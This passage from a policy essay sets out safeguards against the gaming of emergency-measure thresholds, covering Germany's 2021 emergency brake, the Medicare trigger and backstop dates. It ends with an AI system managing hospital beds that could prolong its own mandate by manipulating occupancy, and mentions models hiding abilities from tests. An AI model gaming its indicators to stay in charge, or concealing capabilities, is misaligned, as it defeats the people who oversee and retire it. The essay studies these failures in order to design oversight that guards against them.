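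Vague standards have some of the same advantages as lotteries, and Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who favour vagueness in tax rules and contracts. But people need to know what a rule requires when it closes their businesses or keeps them at home, and courts need something definite to review. Random inspections are a better use of chance because everyone can know the threshold and the probability of a check, as in Gujarat, without knowing which readings inspectors will repeat.

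### Fixed procedures for changing a definition

When officials change a metric's definition, the law can require them to publish a reason, give notice, and report both the old and new figures until the emergency ends. These requirements address changes that take effect just in time to produce the wanted result, such as West Virginia's in September 2020. A ban on changing definitions would go too far, because some revisions are justified.

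Publishing positivity both by tests and by people also lets the authority convert a threshold from one measure to the other. Utah's positivity was 7.3% by tests and 15.4% by people, so a threshold of 5% by tests would correspond to about 10.5% by people. The authority would need to update this ratio regularly, because it changes when more people take repeated tests.

A notice period keeps a bad definition in force for longer. If Iowa had had to wait 30 days to correct its antigen test error, schools would have relied on wrong figures for another month. The law should therefore allow immediate corrections of arithmetic and data errors, and have an independent statistician decide whether a change is really a correction. The evidence for these procedures comes from cases like these, not from experiments.

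### A threshold with a backstop date

Germany combined a public threshold with an expiry date in its "federal emergency brake" of April 2021. Night curfews and limits on private gatherings began in any city or district where weekly cases had exceeded 100 per 100,000 for three days in a row. They ended after five working days in a row below 100, and could not last beyond June 30 whatever the case numbers.

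The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) explains why the court upheld the law. The judges reviewed the choice of indicator and the threshold of 100, and found that the legislature had acted within its discretion. They counted it in the law's favour that the restrictions were short and applied only where cases were high. No part of Germany reached the maximum duration of about two months.

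The judges could carry out this review because the threshold was in the statute. But they ruled on November 19, nearly five months after the restrictions had expired. Judicial review that slow can shape later emergency laws, but it can't lift restrictions while they are still in force.

A backstop date limits the damage from errors that prolong a measure, including hidden hospital beds, a threshold that the rule owner keeps moving, and an indicator that has stopped working. It does not protect against ending too early, and renewal can become routine, as it did in France and Israel. Johnson recommends combining expiry dates with stronger legislative oversight and judicial review. The law could also require a new vote for each renewal and make each renewal shorter than the last.

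### Automatic endings and forced votes

If an emergency measure ends automatically when the metric reaches its threshold, officials cannot ignore the reading, but a false reading also takes effect at once. A more cautious rule would only require officials to decide at that point whether to end the measure.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has had such a rule since 2003. Each year its trustees project whether general government revenue will cover more than 45% of its spending in that year or any of the next six. If the answer is yes two years in a row, they issue a warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and Congress must consider it on an expedited basis.

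The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) counts a warning every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2021. Those 11 warnings led to one proposal, from President George W. Bush in 2008, and no legislation. Both the Bush and Obama administrations said Congress could not compel a president to propose a law. Either chamber can also use a majority vote to change the expedited procedure for considering a proposal. The 2026 Medicare trustees' report triggered a warning for the ninth year in a row, according to AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans.

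Medicare is a hard case because responding to the warning means raising taxes or cutting benefits, whereas ending an emergency may be popular. The result still shows that requiring a proposal achieves little when ignoring it has no consequences. The remedy is to reverse the default, so that the measure ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

| What a low reading does | Advantage | Weakness |
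|---|---|---|
| Ends the measure at once | Officials can't ignore it | A false reading takes effect immediately, so gaming pays most |
| Ends the measure after 14 days unless the legislature votes to keep it | Leaves time to find errors, and inaction ends the measure | Legislators may vote to keep it out of habit |
| Requires officials to publish a decision with reasons | Officials can consider evidence that the indicator misses | Officials can delay or ignore it |

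The middle option seems best for most emergencies. The 14 days are an unnecessary delay if the reading is correct, but they give auditors time to repeat the measurements and statisticians time to look for bunching.

### Additional safeguards for delegated AI systems

When an AI system runs part of the emergency response, the authority should choose an indicator that the system's decisions don't affect. In the hospital example, the system controls admissions and discharges but not how many people fall ill. The number of patients who emergency doctors think need a bed is therefore a better indicator than occupancy. Doctors have to record it separately, which takes time, and their judgement may vary.

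The authority can test how the bed managers would cope, which no indicator of this kind shows, by handing some hospitals back to them for a trial. This is staged lifting with a comparison group. Suppose a monthly lottery picks two of the ten hospitals, and their managers assign the beds for four weeks. With 95 admissions a day across the region, the two hospitals would treat about 530 patients. If the length of stay varies about as much as its average of 8.8 days, the standard error of the measured average is 0.38 days, or 3.6 percentage points of occupancy. One trial is therefore too imprecise to tell 84% from 87%. After six monthly trials, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points.

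Patients in the trial hospitals may wait longer or stay longer. The system could also distort the comparison by sending those hospitals the easier cases, so ambulances should take patients to the nearest hospital during a trial. The trials do maintain the managers' skills. If every hospital has a turn before any has a second, each team practises at least once every nine months, and once every five months on average. The authority also has to keep paying the managers between trials, when the system makes them look unnecessary.

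For capability thresholds, the equivalent of an indicator outside the system's reach is a private test set, whose questions the developer has never seen. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the index that would guide the government's limits on AI companies include private benchmarks, so that it is harder to game. Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 public questions and 65% on 400 private ones of equal difficulty. The gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the model has probably trained on the public questions or similar ones. But a private test doesn't show whether a model is hiding an ability, and outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The test also stops being private if the company can record the questions while its model answers them.

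Testing more often can make the results less informative. Suppose a government has halted a model until the developer's safeguards work. A developer with weak safeguards could hire people to block dangerous requests by hand, at a cost of $1 million a week. If lifting the halt is worth $20 million to the developer, and passing one test is enough, the developer gains by hiring them if tests come more often than once every 20 weeks on average. Developers with weak safeguards would then get the same test results as those with strong ones.

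This example follows the logic of *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), which models an employer testing someone on probation. In the model, the employer either waits a long time for a correct decision or decides at once and risks a mistake. Tests designed to detect success identify good candidates sooner and leave bad ones waiting, while tests designed to detect failure do the reverse. An employer who can commit in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when almost certain of the answer. This is a reason to write the schedule of tests into the law, so that officials can't drop it when they become impatient.

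### The hospital-bed rule, rewritten

In the original example, the AI system's mandate ended once occupancy had stayed below 85% for 14 days. The version below applies these remedies.

| Part of the rule | New wording | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main indicator | Expected occupancy is the seven-day average of patients whom emergency doctors judge to need a bed, times the bed managers' average stay, divided by 1,000 beds. Patients discharged in the past 60 days don't count. | Doctors could change their standards, or hospitals could lose the nurses for some of the 1,000 beds |
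| Second indicator | The level of influenza virus in sewage must be lower than on the day the mandate began. | Heavy rain could lower the reading |
| Measurement | The regional auditor collects both figures and rechecks a random 20% of the doctors' records without notice. | The government that wants a certain answer may control the auditor's budget |
| Trials | Each month a lottery returns two hospitals to their managers for four weeks. An update to the system starts a new series of trials. | Frequent updates could prevent the trials from ever becoming precise |
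| Ending | If expected occupancy is below 85% and the sewage condition holds for 14 days, the mandate ends 14 days later, unless the regional assembly votes to keep it for 30 days and publishes its reasons. | The assembly could extend it every month |
| Revisions | A new definition takes effect after 30 days, and the auditor keeps publishing the old figure. | An authority that plans ahead can still change the rule in its own favour |
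| Backstop date | The mandate ends after six months unless the assembly passes a new law. | The date could fall at the peak of an outbreak |

The new indicator fixes two of the earlier failures. When 100 patients a day needed a bed, the system could lower occupancy to 84% by discharging people too soon. Expected occupancy would be 100 × 8.8 / 1,000, or 88%, however quickly it discharged them. When 95 a day later needed a bed, the system could fill the hospitals to 87% with postponed operations, but expected occupancy would be 83.6% and the mandate could end. Because the indicator leaves out recently discharged patients, the system also can't prolong its mandate by sending home people who soon return.

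The result is still sensitive to the average patient stay under the managers. At 95 patients a day, expected occupancy reaches 85% if that average is 8.95 days. If the true average is 8.8 days, the average measured over six trials would exceed 8.95 about one time in six, and the system would stay in charge unnecessarily until the backstop date. Using the average from before the emergency would avoid this error but miss any real decline in the managers' skill.

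The rule is also much longer than the original, so fewer patients and staff will understand it. And it works only if there are still bed managers to take over. If the region cuts their jobs to pay for the AI system, the readings could satisfy every condition even though the hospitals have nobody to manage the beds.
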